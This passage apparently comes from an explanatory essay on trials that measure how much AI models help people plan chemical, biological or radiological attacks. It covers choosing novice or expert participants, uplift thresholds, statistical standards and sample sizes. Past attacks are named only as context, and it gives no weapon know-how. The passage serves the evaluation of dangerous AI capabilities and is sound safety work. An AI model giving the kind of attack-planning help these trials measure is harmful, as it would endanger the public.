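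Investigators could test some of these explanations directly by giving one group several weeks of training with AI, letting both groups ask people for help, or paying a large bonus for success. If none of these changed the difference much, the company would have better grounds for extrapolating from the trial.

### Are novices the right people to study?

Some critics think trials of novices measure the wrong thing. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had members with graduate training in chemistry and biology. According to the FBI, a senior researcher at an American biodefence laboratory carried out the 2001 anthrax letter attacks. People like these may need help with only one or two steps, and they can tell good advice from bad. AI could therefore become useful to them well before it lets a beginner finish a project, and a company that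 waited for novices to succeed before acting would be too late.

Gupta and colleagues deliberately studied people with a little scientific training. For chemical, biological and radiological plans, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the subject. Gupta and colleagues argue that people with more skill can already plan or carry out attacks without AI, and that including them would mix existing ability with uplift.

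The second argument is weak because random assignment would put equally skilled people in both groups. The first is also doubtful. Aum Shinrikyo's trained members tried and failed to make biological weapons, so training evidently doesn't remove every obstacle.

A better argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a mass killing, whatever their training. A country with 300 million people and 200,000 holders of biology doctorates would have about 300 potential attackers without a doctorate and 0.2 with one. Novices would then pose the greater total risk unless trained attackers were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed, which is possible for a project that beginners almost never complete.

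The country would also have many people between those extremes, such as biology graduates and laboratory technicians. They may be the most useful group to study next, since they are fairly common and have practical skills. Because their experience varies widely, investigators could have each person do two similar tasks in random order, one with AI and one without. Comparing people with themselves would remove much of the noise, but the tasks would need to be equally hard, and what people learn from the first could help them with the second.

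According to the METR post, studies of experts will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when a team is designing something new. Until such studies exist, a company that finds little uplift among novices shouldn't conclude that trained people get little help.

### How much uplift is too much?

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that regulators and designers don't currently need an uplift trial to lead to a yes-or-no decision. But companies have to decide whether to release each model, so somebody has to judge when the uplift is too large.

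Gupta and colleagues had one group plan without the model, another plan with it, and a third plan without it on the first day and revise with it on the second. They decided in advance that the model would count as providing "material uplift" if it raised at least one rating by 10% of the scale's range, with a statistically significant difference, both when people planned from scratch and when they revised.

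Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon retrained the model and changed its content filters before the wider release, and in a further test the model no longer crossed the threshold. The study shows that a company can act on a rule it wrote in advance, but not that the rule was the right one.

The criterion requires uplift in both comparisons, but an attacker needs only one kind of help. A model that greatly improved first drafts but did nothing for existing plans would pass. In the revision comparison, nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day could have come from four more hours of work.

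A separate criterion compared experts' estimates for AI-assisted plans with the success rates of real plots. The threshold for biological plans to cause mass casualties was 4%. None of the 89 real plots had caused 100 casualties, so the threshold was based on the four that had caused ten or more. The biological plans fell below it only because Gupta and colleagues used the lower of the two expert groups' averages, 2.6%. The midpoint between the two averages was about 11%. The criterion also didn't account for how plans written without AI scored, so it couldn't show whether the model was responsible for the result.

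Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to divide the success rate with AI by the rate without it, and give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. The two kinds of threshold can lead to opposite decisions. The table applies both to success rates, with 10% of the range taken as ten percentage points.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | At least fivefold? | At least ten points higher? |
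|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | Yes | No |
| 7% | 22% | No | Yes |
| 55% | 69% | No | Yes |

The second row is close to the METR post's example of a future result showing larger uplift, a rise of 15 percentage points. That rise would bring the completion rate to more than three times that of Hong's internet-only group, but less than five times. A fivefold increase is impossible on a task that more than 20% of people complete without AI.

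The ratio is also unreliable when nobody succeeds without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as infinite in that case and recommend the highest level of scrutiny. But if AI made no difference and only one person in Hong's whole trial had completed the sequence, there would still have been about a 50% chance that this person was in the AI group, which would make the ratio infinite.

Researchers disagree about the statistical standard too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a threshold of *p* < 0.005 for new causal claims, to prevent false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues would keep the usual 0.05 threshold and aim for a 95% chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter, because they think missing a dangerous model is worse than delaying a safe one. A trial just large enough to meet that target would have about a 79% chance of detecting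 the same effect at the 0.005 threshold.

For release decisions, Vaccaro and colleagues' approach makes more sense, because a false alarm usually wastes money and time, while a missed danger could kill people. They also insist that a statistically nonsignificant result doesn't show that a model is safe. Investigators have to show that all plausible effects are smaller than the threshold. On the main outcome in Hong's trial, the plausible range for the ratio went up to 2.62, which rules out a fivefold increase but not a doubling.

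Neither kind of threshold measures the danger, which also depends on how many people try, how often they would succeed without AI, and how much harm they would do. If 100 people a year attempted an attack and one in 10,000 succeeded without AI, a fivefold increase in the success rate would mean one successful attack every 20 years instead of every 100. If one in a million succeeded without AI, the same increase would mean one every 2,000 years. A trial can help estimate the ratio, but the other numbers have to come from elsewhere, and the company should publish the ones it used.

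The company should also state before the trial which results would change its conclusion. Otherwise, a company that hopes to release a model can call almost any result reassuring. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks companies to report which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. The standard mainly covers benchmarks and has only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, but this requirement suits both.

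If the company sets the threshold first, it can also work out how large the trial must be. Suppose it wants to show that the model doesn't double novices' success. If 7% succeed without AI, it would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling, even if the model made no difference. If 30% succeed without AI, about 76 people in each group would be enough. The company could therefore test more kinds of people or more steps if it chose tasks that a fair number of novices can finish unaided.
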